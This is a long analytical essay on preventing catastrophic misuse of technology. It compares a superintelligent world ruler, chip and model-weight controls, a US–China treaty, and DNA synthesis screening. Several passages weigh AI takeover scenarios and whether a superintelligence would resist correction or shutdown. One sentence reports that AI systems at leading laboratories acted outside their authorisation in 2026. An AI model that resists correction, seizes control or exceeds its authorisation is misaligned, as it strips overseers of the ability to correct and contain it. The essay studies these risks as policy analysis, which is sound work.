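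The claim that states are losing the power to police is harder to defend. Torres's own article quotes Bostrom's view that cheaper cameras and better AI may soon make universal surveillance affordable, which would strengthen the police. The Japanese police failed to stop Aum Shinrikyo mainly because they hesitated, not because technology had weakened them. Torres also retells a scenario from Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum, in which a blackmailer in Nigeria spies on women and girls abroad through their computers. In the real case behind the scenario, the blackmailer lived in California and the FBI caught him. A blackmailer in another country might have escaped, but that supports better extradition and much less clearly supports a new ruler of the world.

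A state could be as strong as ever and still be unable to stop every attack, and if one pathogen is enough to cause a catastrophe, missing one attack would be fatal. This is a better argument for Torres's conclusion than the decline of the state, but it sets a very high standard for any ruler. The supersingleton meets that standard by definition, since Torres assumes a machine that is friendly and vastly capable. A human authority with good AI tools would also look much better if its supporters could assume that it worked.

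The machine would also have to exist before the dangerous technologies spread, and AI is one of those technologies. Torres calls the idea of a machine "Philosopher King" fantastical and notes that AI already causes problems in courts. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Researchers found it no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so its performance is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but its use in courts shows that officials can start relying on a machine's judgement before anyone has established that the judgement is good.

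### Rulers that would enforce only a few rules

A superintelligence could rule without managing people's lives. In 2001 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "Sysop", short for system operator, a superintelligence that would act as a kind of operating system for the physical world. People could do almost anything they liked with their own bodies and property, and the Sysop would block only actions that violated someone else's rights. Bostrom's discreet enforcer of background conditions is similar, but he doesn't specify the conditions.

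The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" in 2012 to delay the arrival of much stronger AI until people understood it better. The Nanny would be smarter than humans, but not enormously, with a worldwide surveillance system and a large force of robots. It would suppress technologies that threatened its mission and avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. It would have to hand over control within 200 years, to a more intelligent AI rather than to people.

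Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend their thought experiment of a "God Machine", a computer that monitors every human mind. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine changes their mind within nanoseconds without their noticing. It lets people decide to commit petty theft or evade tax, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents a greater harm. Persson and Savulescu don't expect anyone to build such a machine in the foreseeable future.

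Even with short lists of rules, these rulers would have to decide a great deal. A ruler told to "prevent violations of rights" would have to decide whether pollution, insults or risky experiments violate anyone's rights. To enforce a single ban on building deadly pathogens, it would have to judge most work in microbiology. The philosopher John Harris says that a machine able to make such judgements would think for itself. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he imagines a God Machine that decides that pleasure leads people into wrongdoing, and so engineers all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. The example is deliberately extreme, and a more likely failure is a ruler that starts with a narrow ban and keeps finding good reasons to widen it.

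### Does a singleton have to be oppressive?

In November 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on the blog they shared. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson's *Total Tech Wars* warned that people can start a total war just by believing in one. If they think their opponents will accept only complete victory, they stop cooperating with them and tolerate little dissent or luxury at home. People can see any important technology this way, as a weapon they must get first and never share. Hanson thought it far better for inventors to seek profits and let themselves depend on other firms.

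Yudkowsky replied in *Singletons Rule OK* that he was making a claim about technology, not recommending a war. If one project's AI improved fast enough, it could become a singleton, and its goals would determine what it did next. An AI that cared nothing for people might get 10 units of whatever it wanted by trading with them and 1,000 by taking everything, so it would take everything. But other possible minds in the same position would not kill anyone or tell people how to live.

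Yudkowsky feared a future without a singleton more than a future with one. Many independent powers, each able to attack the others, would spend vast resources on defence and race one another to consume the stars. A sadist could torture captive minds in a private star system, and nobody could rescue them. He argued that anyone who wants slavery to end everywhere needs some way of preventing it everywhere. Even if no AI could pull far ahead of the rest, he would still want a constitutional system, with a master account that people controlled by majority vote.

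Hanson conceded that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind to have, but he objected to how they might get one. He wrote that a group announcing a plan for its AI to take over the world would seem to be declaring total war on everyone else. If the AI could not take over easily, the announcement might cause a serious and needless conflict. Yudkowsky answered that he cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket, and that his project had not attacked anyone.

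Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about singletons than about AI. Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions, but he found it hard to believe that an AI could go from well below human ability to far above it in less than a week.

Yudkowsky showed that a singleton doesn't have to be oppressive to meet the definition. It is much harder to show that anyone could build a good one, and he has become very pessimistic about whether anyone could. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Hanson's worry also applies to Torres's proposal, since governments might attack a project about to produce their replacement.

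### Freedom as being left alone

Torres takes the idea of a social contract from Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people without a common power over them live in fear, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. To escape this, they agree to obey a sovereign who keeps the peace. They remain free wherever the sovereign has made no law, so a ruler that made few laws would leave them a great deal of freedom. Hobbes also held that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, and Torres thinks modern states may soon be unable to do so.

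Some of Hobbes's reasons for trusting a sovereign do not apply to a superintelligence. He argued that a king is only as rich and strong as his subjects, so he has a motive to treat them well. A superintelligence with robots would not need subjects. A king is also mortal and has to sleep, so his subjects can kill him if he becomes unbearable. John Locke objected that submitting to an absolute ruler for protection from other people was like escaping from polecats and foxes only to be eaten by lions. The difference in power between a superintelligence and its subjects would be much greater than that between a king and his.

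Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) describes "negative" liberty as the area in which a person can act unobstructed by others. Who governs is a separate question, and Berlin accepted that a liberal-minded despot could leave people much of this freedom. Private violence also reduces negative liberty. More than 400,000 people are murdered in a typical year, and many more live with violent partners or in forced labour. A Sysop would stop all of this, along with the crimes of governments. If it kept to its rules, most people would probably face less interference than they do now.

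Persson and Savulescu make a similar argument for the God Machine. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes their claim that "we are not free to commit serious crime even now", because the law forbids it. They argue that the machine would only make impossible what is already illegal, so there would be no victims.

They also argue that someone whom the machine never has to correct acts freely. Suppose you decide to stay in a room without knowing that somebody has locked the door. Your reasons are the same as they would be if the door were open, so in their view you stay freely. Harris replies with the case of a man whose government has secretly cancelled his passport. He never tries to travel and never finds out, but he has still lost something he valued. Berlin's account supports Harris, because it holds that freedom depends on how many doors are open to a person, including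 those the person never tries.

Harris seems to be right that an unnoticed loss of freedom is still a loss, but this doesn't show that the loss matters much when it is the freedom to murder. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, points out that critics must explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than people behaving well. This is very hard to justify for the gravest crimes, because the victims lose far more freedom than the criminals would if they were stopped.

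If people knew about the ruler, some would also avoid lawful reading and conversation, as some people seem to have done after Snowden's disclosures. The ruler could prevent this by keeping its existence secret, but then nobody could object to anything it did.

### Freedom as having no master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes for his whole life, but only because the master allows it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. A government can interfere with people without dominating them if they share effective control over it.

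By this standard, a superintelligent ruler that no one could check would dominate everyone on Earth, including people it never interfered with. Rost examines a milder arrangement than Torres's, in which a constitution limits the machine to one area, such as monitoring treaties, and national governments keep all other powers. Humans can suspend or dissolve its role and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost concludes that it would still dominate people, because written limits mean little if nobody can enforce them in practice. Reformers can restructure a human institution that dominates people or replace its officials, but no institutional reform would close the gap in ability that causes the domination here.

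Rost also argues that the usual checks on power would fail together. Even if a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor, judge the inflation figures and appoint someone else. Suppose each of three checks misses an abuse 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases. If all three depend on the same overseers understanding the superintelligence, and the overseers fail to understand it 20 per cent of the time, all three miss the abuse in 20 per cent of cases.

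Rost probably goes too far in treating the gap in ability as decisive. A patient who knows little medicine can still dismiss a surgeon, and people could still check a superintelligence's power, however clever it was, if it reliably accepted correction. Rost regards whether it would as an open technical question. The machine would have to value correction, be physically unable to resist it, or be too weak to resist, which a superintelligence by assumption is not. But even if the machine were perfectly obedient, people would still need to know when to correct it. A patient can usually tell whether an operation worked, but only the superintelligence might be able to tell whether its policies had.

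Another reply is that a ruler with fixed rules is less like a master than like gravity, which prevents people from doing many things but dominates nobody, because it has no will. This would be a good answer if the ruler applied its rules mechanically, though whoever wrote the rules would then have dominated everyone who came later. But a machine that has to decide which experiments are dangerous uses judgement, and people would be subject to that judgement.

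However, Pettit counts private power as domination too, so non-domination does not simply favour having no ruler. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, anyone with a bomb in the kitchen could threaten a city and make demands of it. A superintelligence would replace thousands of such potential masters with one that would be far more powerful but might also be far less likely to hurt anybody.

Immanuel Kant rejected world monarchy in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) because he thought laws lose force as a government grows larger, and that a "soulless despotism" would crush the seeds of good and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred separate states in a peaceful federation, even though they might go to war. A superintelligence could enforce laws equally firmly everywhere, so it might avoid the collapse. That weakens Kant's practical objection but makes the despotism worse, because it might not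 end.

### A scientist who may not do one kind of research

Suppose a virologist who hopes to design a vaccine wants to find out how a family of bird viruses could start spreading through the air between people. The ruler judges that the results would let almost anyone start a pandemic, so it blocks her orders for the DNA she needs. It never interferes with her in any other way, so she can still say what she likes, move anywhere and study any other virus.

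Judged by non-interference, she has lost one option, though it may be the one she cares about most. She can weigh that loss against her own safety. Suppose that without the ruler there would be a devastation every 1,000 years on average, each killing 15 per cent of humanity. Her chance of dying in one over a 40-year career would be about 0.6 per cent, and she might reasonably accept that risk to do her life's work. But if devastations came every five or six years, as in the earlier calculation from Sotos's equation, she would have about a two in three chance of dying in one before she retired. Other people also have a stake in the decision, since they would share the danger but not her interest in bird viruses.

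Judged by non-domination, the ban is only a small part of the problem. The virologist's neighbour, a baker who has never wanted to study viruses, is as unfree as she is, because the ruler could ban something he cares about tomorrow and neither of them could stop it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit suggests asking whether people who lose a public decision can put it down to bad luck or have to see it as the act of someone else's will. The virologist could call her loss bad luck if the decision had been made by a panel that people shared control over, but she has no share in controlling the ruler.

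How the ruler enforces the ban also matters. If it tells her the order is forbidden, she knows what it has done and can complain. A ruler that wanted to stay hidden might make her experiments fail, and she could spend ten years thinking she was bad at her job. A God Machine that treated the research as a grave wrong might make her lose interest in it. She would then be content, but unable to object. A ruler that hides its interference to spare people's feelings therefore takes away their chance to contest it.

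### Consent, appeal, removal and exit

The virologist might have voted for the ruler. Her consent would put her in a better position than someone the ruler had conquered, but consent could never be unanimous, because would-be attackers and many peaceful people would refuse. Within a century, almost everyone alive would have been born after the vote. Harris compares accepting the God Machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu answer that it is more like accepting laws, because the machine removes so little freedom. Their comparison would be more convincing if people could repeal the machine's rules. Regular votes on whether to keep the ruler would help, if voters could judge its record and it did not manipulate them.

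An appeal would give the virologist a chance to show that the ruler had made a mistake. But a full explanation of the ban might also reveal how to start a pandemic, so the hearing would have to be secret. Suppose there were 10,000 such appeals a year, each before nine new jurors. If one person in a million would use the secret to destroy civilization, such a person would hear it about once every 11 years. A permanent court of 90 judges would have only about a one in 11,000 chance of including such a person, but the ruler would know the judges very well and might learn how to persuade them. The court would also need the power to overturn the ruler's decisions, and a wrong decision in the virologist's favour could release the pathogen.

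Persson and Savulescu suggest that a democratically elected assembly could review the God Machine. The assembly could decide borderline cases, but it could never permit the killing or torture of innocent people. If its members were about to do so, the machine would change their minds. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit by pointing out that voters can make terrible choices, and give Hitler as an example. His party never won a majority in a free election, and President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor, but it was the largest party, so the example still supports their argument. However, a machine that can change legislators' minds could protect itself in the same way, and the assembly could not tell whether a vote to keep the machine had been its own decision.

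Letting people remove the superintelligence would answer Pettit's objection most directly. Ancient Rome gave dictators great power for up to six months, and Rost points out that this worked while other Romans could enforce that limit. People could have an off switch that stopped the superintelligence but gave nobody command of it, which would make the switch less tempting to steal than Yudkowsky's master account. They would also need a rule for when to use it. Yudkowsky's master account requires an 80 per cent majority, but if removal required the same, the superintelligence could stay in power by pleasing just over a fifth of the voters. A simple majority would make removal easier, but it would also make mistaken removals more likely.

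Each removal would leave a gap in protection. With 0.18 attempts a year and no other policing, switching the ruler off for one month would carry about a 1.5 per cent chance of devastation. This is a minimum, because plotters who knew the date could wait for it. Human police could cover the gap if states kept them trained, but Rost expects lower levels of government to hand more and more of their work to a machine that does it better. After a few decades, people might still have the right to switch off the ruler but depend on it too much to risk doing so.

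People could leave the superintelligence's rule only if there were somewhere it did not govern. Even a small territory without any policing could shelter an attacker, so the ruler would have to control what its inhabitants could make or take in and out. It might withhold only the DNA or machines that a pandemic weapon requires and otherwise leave them alone. That could work as long as the weapon required something hard to obtain, but human governments might then be able to control the supply themselves, and they would have much less need of a superintelligence. If anyone could make the weapon from common materials, the ruler could not safely let people live beyond its reach.

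## Proposals to keep the most dangerous AI in few hands

Governments and companies already have to decide who may use the strongest AI systems. Some researchers want the United States and China to keep the most dangerous ones away from terrorists and other small groups. Restricting access would be far less intrusive than watching everyone, as long as attackers needed these systems and could not get them elsewhere. But as AI becomes cheaper, an authority would have to watch more people.

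### How much AI helps attackers

Many would-be attackers lack expertise, and AI might supply it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI could give a group like Aum Shinrikyo step-by-step guidance on designing a pathogen, finding the materials and spreading it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. If AI made ten times as many people capable of an attack, the median survival time in Sotos's equation would be ten times shorter. To offset that, an authority would have to stop about 99.96 per cent of attempts instead of 99.6 per cent.

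The evidence that AI does this is mixed. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests, but answering questions about viruses is different from growing them. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About half could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Four people with AI and five without it completed the main sequence of tasks.

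Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though this may have been chance. The participants were novices, whereas Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and the models released since the trial are much stronger.

Developers have been more cautious than the trial might suggest is necessary. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each put stronger safeguards on some models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Being unable to rule this out is weaker than having evidence that the models do help. A company may also have commercial reasons to exaggerate its model's power or play down its dangers, so its own assessment is a poor substitute for a new trial.

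### Guarding chips, models and access

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named the chips and the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would compare these records with the chips on site and make sure nobody resold chips declared broken.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect features built into AI chips to reduce smuggling but not end it. A chip can estimate its position, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, from the time signals take to reach it from several known places. It could shut itself down if it were smuggled into the wrong country, and it might also need regular permission from its supplier to keep working.

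Companies would also have to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues want security strong enough to stop terrorists and employees who think AI should be free to all, but not the best foreign spies. Stopping those spies could take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the many Chinese nationals at American AI companies. Governments would agree to ban publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

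Public AI services would refuse dangerous requests, filter their answers and check who their users are. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after proving her identity. This would restrict her less than a complete ban on her research, though she would still need permission.

None of this requires a single world authority, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue against trying to create one. If one state raced to build a superintelligence and dominate the others, they expect its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The great powers would deter one another with the threat of sabotage and cooperate only against smaller actors. As a precedent for this cooperation, they cite the American programme that helped secure nuclear and chemical weapons material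 in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The two parts of this strategy may work against each other. A complete record of where a country keeps its chips would help inspectors find missing ones, but it would also help a rival choose what to sabotage. China and the United States might therefore refuse to share the records that would make the tracking reliable.

### A treaty led by two powers

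The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has a stricter plan. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop governments as well as terrorists from building a superintelligence. They mainly fear that it would kill everyone. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

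The 2025 treaty would ban training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be free of controls. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

By a rough calculation, someone who stayed within that limit could pass the lower threshold in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the upper one. This assumes 16 H100s, each running at half its maximum speed of about 10^15 operations a second. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore break the rule on approval fairly easily, but training a forbidden model on it would be slow.

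The United States and China would start as the only members of the council that governed the treaty, and could admit other powerful states. The two countries would also use their own intelligence services to check on each other. If a country refused to comply, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but let everyone else continue, they would probably gain a couple of years.

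This proposal is closer to a world authority than anything Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Like the 1946 plan, it would police only one technology, though companies and states would keep their chips. But it would not be a singleton, because nobody could overrule the United States and China if they disagreed, and neither could easily punish the other.

The treaty would also come too late for some models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are above the proposed limit, and anyone can download them. The treaty could prevent stronger successors but could not recall existing copies. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, an authority would have to control how people used their computers as well as how they trained models. Scher and colleagues want to stop the training of stronger models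 before that happens, because controls on use would be much more invasive.

### What happens as training gets cheaper

Chips are a useful chokepoint only while a dangerous model requires a lot of them. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability about threefold each year. Suppose that a model able to guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen takes 10,000 H100s running for 100 days. If the trend continued, the same run would need far fewer chips within a few years:

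| Years from now | Chips needed | Cost of chips at 2025 prices | Where an authority would have to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $310 million | Large data centres |
| 2 | 1,100 | $35 million | Smaller data centres |
| 4 | 120 | $4 million | Company and university server rooms |
| 6 | 14 | $430,000 | Ordinary offices |
| 8 | 2 | $60,000 | Private homes |

After six years, the attacker would need fewer than 16 chips, the number that the treaty lets anyone keep without monitoring. The authority could lower the limit, but it would have to inspect many more people, most of them harmless. Satellites can find a large undeclared data centre, but not two chips in a spare room. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

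The computation needed could also fall suddenly. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut it about sevenfold, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would. An authority that had planned for a steady decline would have found its limits out of date almost at once.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict AI research too. If the restrictions slowed the yearly fall in the number of chips needed from threefold to 1.5-fold, an attacker would have to wait about 16 years, instead of six, before 16 chips were enough. That would be a large gain, but the authority would have to watch people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they suggest interviews, intelligence gathering and rewards for whistle-blowers. The 1946 consultants had hoped to avoid this kind of work.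 Monitoring researchers would also become less effective if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

The comparison with uranium is weakest here. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on a physical bottleneck. A better training method, by contrast, may be short enough to send in an email. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the comparison raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for particular industries.

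The table may be too pessimistic. The threefold fall is an average from past models, and it may slow. Nobody knows the smallest amount of computation that could produce a dangerous model. If that amount is large, chips could remain a good chokepoint for a long time.

### Open models and the four-month delay

A small group does not have to train a dangerous model if someone else publishes one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That estimate is for general ability, and the delay may be longer or shorter in biology. If the delay in biology is similar, even a company that guards its model perfectly can stop small groups from getting the same ability for only about four months.

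Falling costs can't explain such a short delay, because if training costs fall threefold each year, they drop by only about 30 per cent in four months. The companies that publish open models probably keep up mainly because they have large budgets. With costs falling at that rate, a group with a thousandth of a leading company's budget would have to wait more than six years before it could afford to train an equally capable model.

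An effective ban on publishing dangerous models could therefore turn a delay of months into one of years. This seems the most useful part of the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues, because it would not require searching private homes, at least at first. But every country with a capable developer would have to obey the ban, since a single release would defeat it. Thieves could also defeat it by copying the weights of a closed model.

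Once a group has a model on its own computers, the developer can no longer see how it is used. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that safeguards modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer sufficient for this reason. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

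In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that dangerous AI abilities will spread and wants society to prepare during the delay before they do, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". She considers this approach more realistic and less authoritarian than nonproliferation. *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, similarly argues that export controls can't keep up with software that is easy to copy, and recommends AI that detects and blocks attacks.

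How well this works depends on which defences have to be ready in time. A software company might fix a flaw within four months, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that power grids and water systems sometimes run unrepaired software for years. A new vaccine would probably take longer than four months to develop, test and distribute. A longer delay would therefore help Toner's approach too, if governments used the extra time to build defences.

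### The case for a monopoly

Some supporters of tighter control argue that somebody has to hold a monopoly on the strongest AI. They expect such AI to produce cheap weapons that are much easier to attack with than to defend against. Threats of retaliation may restrain two or three powers but become less reliable as more actors get the weapons. Defenders have to prepare for every weapon, while an attacker can pick one they neglected or release two pandemics at once.

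On this view, whoever builds superintelligence first, probably the United States and China, must stop everyone else from building it. The public could still use powerful AI after the authorities had made it safe. A hospital, for example, might have a superhuman AI medical researcher that would refuse to design a pathogen.

According to the same argument, life under the monopoly would probably be tolerable. If AI made the world economy 100 times larger, giving everyone today's average income would cost only 1 per cent of it. Even if a handful of people controlled everything, a few of them might be generous enough to pay. The others could not easily get rid of the generous ones, because each would have weapons to retaliate with.

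This last step undermines the argument. If ten rulers each independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of using such weapons in a given year, the chance that at least one did so within a century would be about 63 per cent. Ten armed rulers are much safer than ten million armed citizens, but the public's safety would still depend on a standoff among people able to destroy everyone. A generous income would not make people free in Pettit's sense either, because they could not stop the rulers, or less generous successors, from taking it away.

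The claim that a monopoly is necessary also depends on the monopoly being enforceable. If one cheap weapon is enough to defeat decentralised defence, the monopolists would fail by missing a single hidden workshop. They might have a superintelligence to help them search, but people would then face most of the problems of living under a supersingleton.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a fair reply to supporters of a race, and also a reason to prefer their treaty to a monopoly, because the treaty would deny superintelligence to the governments that enforce it.

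In 2026 AI systems at leading laboratories acted outside their authorisation, so keeping the strongest systems in a few places would still leave those places dangerous. It would also make them more attractive to anyone planning an AI-enabled coup. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Wang himself wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humans staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

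### Talks between the United States and China

Any of these plans would need the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, to work together. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* introduces essays by American and Chinese experts on whether the two countries could cooperate against small groups that misuse AI. The experts belong to an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019, and they can't commit either government.

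The official talks are newer and cover much less than the proposed treaty. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The official statements describe its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two governments to share good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

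Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The promise concerns the two countries' armies, so even if both sides keep it, it does nothing to keep AI from terrorists.

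The two countries are still competing over chips. Three days before the meeting, the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to make its own. If China succeeds, the United States will be less able to track the world's chips through its exports, and any worldwide register will depend more on Chinese cooperation. Policies meant to preserve the American lead could therefore weaken the chokepoint in the chip supply that both countries would need to stop small groups from causing catastrophe.

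The United States may also keep postponing any joint limit because it wants a larger lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down comfortably, and nobody had a clear answer. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to rule out a council with power over American companies.

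So far, the two governments have accepted no shared limit on training, no inspectors and no penalties. The incident channel could still be useful against a small group. If thieves stole a dangerous model in one country, an early warning might help the other protect its laboratories and DNA suppliers. But the first government might prefer to hide an embarrassing theft, and no higher authority could make it report one.

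## Protection without a single authority

The proposals discussed so far give the decisive power to one body, or to two governments acting together. The rival view is that many bodies can each do a limited job, so nobody needs that much power. Someone who wants to start a pandemic needs knowledge, materials, equipment, time and perhaps helpers. Suppliers, universities, police forces and health agencies can each make one of these harder to get, or limit the damage afterwards. None of them has to watch everybody, and anyone who took control of one would still face the others.

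Several barriers can together stop nearly all attacks even if each one often fails. Suppose an attacker must get past four barriers run by separate bodies, and each stops 80 per cent of attempts. If the barriers fail independently, 0.2^4, or 0.16 per cent, of attempts succeed. Together they stop 99.84 per cent, which is better than the 99.6 per cent that followed from Sotos's equation. Seven such barriers would let through about 1.3 attempts in 100,000, which is the strict limit for Bostrom's 8,000 attackers.

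Real barriers won't be fully independent, because a skilled attacker will do better against all of them. If one attacker in a hundred can beat each barrier nine times in ten, about 0.8 per cent of all attempts get past all four barriers, five times as many as without these skilled attackers. The departments of a world authority would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because they would share rulers, software and training.

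### Who checks orders for DNA

Screening DNA orders is a working example of dispersed protection. Biologists routinely buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls this step the key chokepoint for stopping misuse, because it turns a sequence on a computer into physical material. The supplier compares each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

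Gene synthesis companies began screening orders before any government told them to. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and within a few years private groups had written screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Suppliers also formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to a common standard. The American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal research money. In May 2025 an executive order called for a replacement policy, which arrived 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

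The rules varied widely from place to place in late 2026. The British and European entries describe the rules as of mid-2026.

| Place | Rule | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| California | Law signed in September 2026 | Suppliers that make or sell synthetic DNA in the state |
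| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet, but it would cover every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| China | No national rule | Nobody, although some large suppliers have promised to follow the consortium's standard |

The new federal policy is much stricter than its predecessor for the people it covers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will test the screening tools and the suppliers instead of taking the suppliers' word. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole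 institution. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screening tool has authorised.

Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the federal government funds about 75 per cent of American life sciences research, so the policy covers most legitimate science. But a terrorist is unlikely to hold a federal research grant, so the policy will stop him only if suppliers apply the same checks to private customers, which it does not require. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the checks to the whole market, and bills to do this were pending in both chambers in November.

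California's law applies regardless of who funds the buyer. A supplier that breaks it may have to pay up to $5,000 a day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). That is at most about $1.8 million a year, which would hurt a small company more than a large one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) ties the law to the federal framework of September 2024 and excludes later federal changes unless the state legislature adopts them. Washington has just replaced that framework, so suppliers may have to follow an old standard in California and a new one for federal customers. An opinion article, The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

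### How many suppliers take part, and how well they do

Nobody seems to publish a reliable count of the suppliers that screen. The consortium has said for years that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but that is a share of production, and a hundred small companies could make up the remaining fifth. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* claims only that many of the largest and most responsible suppliers already screen, and Mehta and Hopkins describe the smaller ones as inconsistent in 2024.

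The campaign group ARI (2026) reports that even in the United States, several companies shipped pieces of tightly regulated viruses in recent tests without asking the buyer any questions. A piece of a virus is not a weapon, and the companies that failed may be a small part of the market. But an attacker needs only one careless supplier, so careful practice by most of the industry is only partly reassuring.

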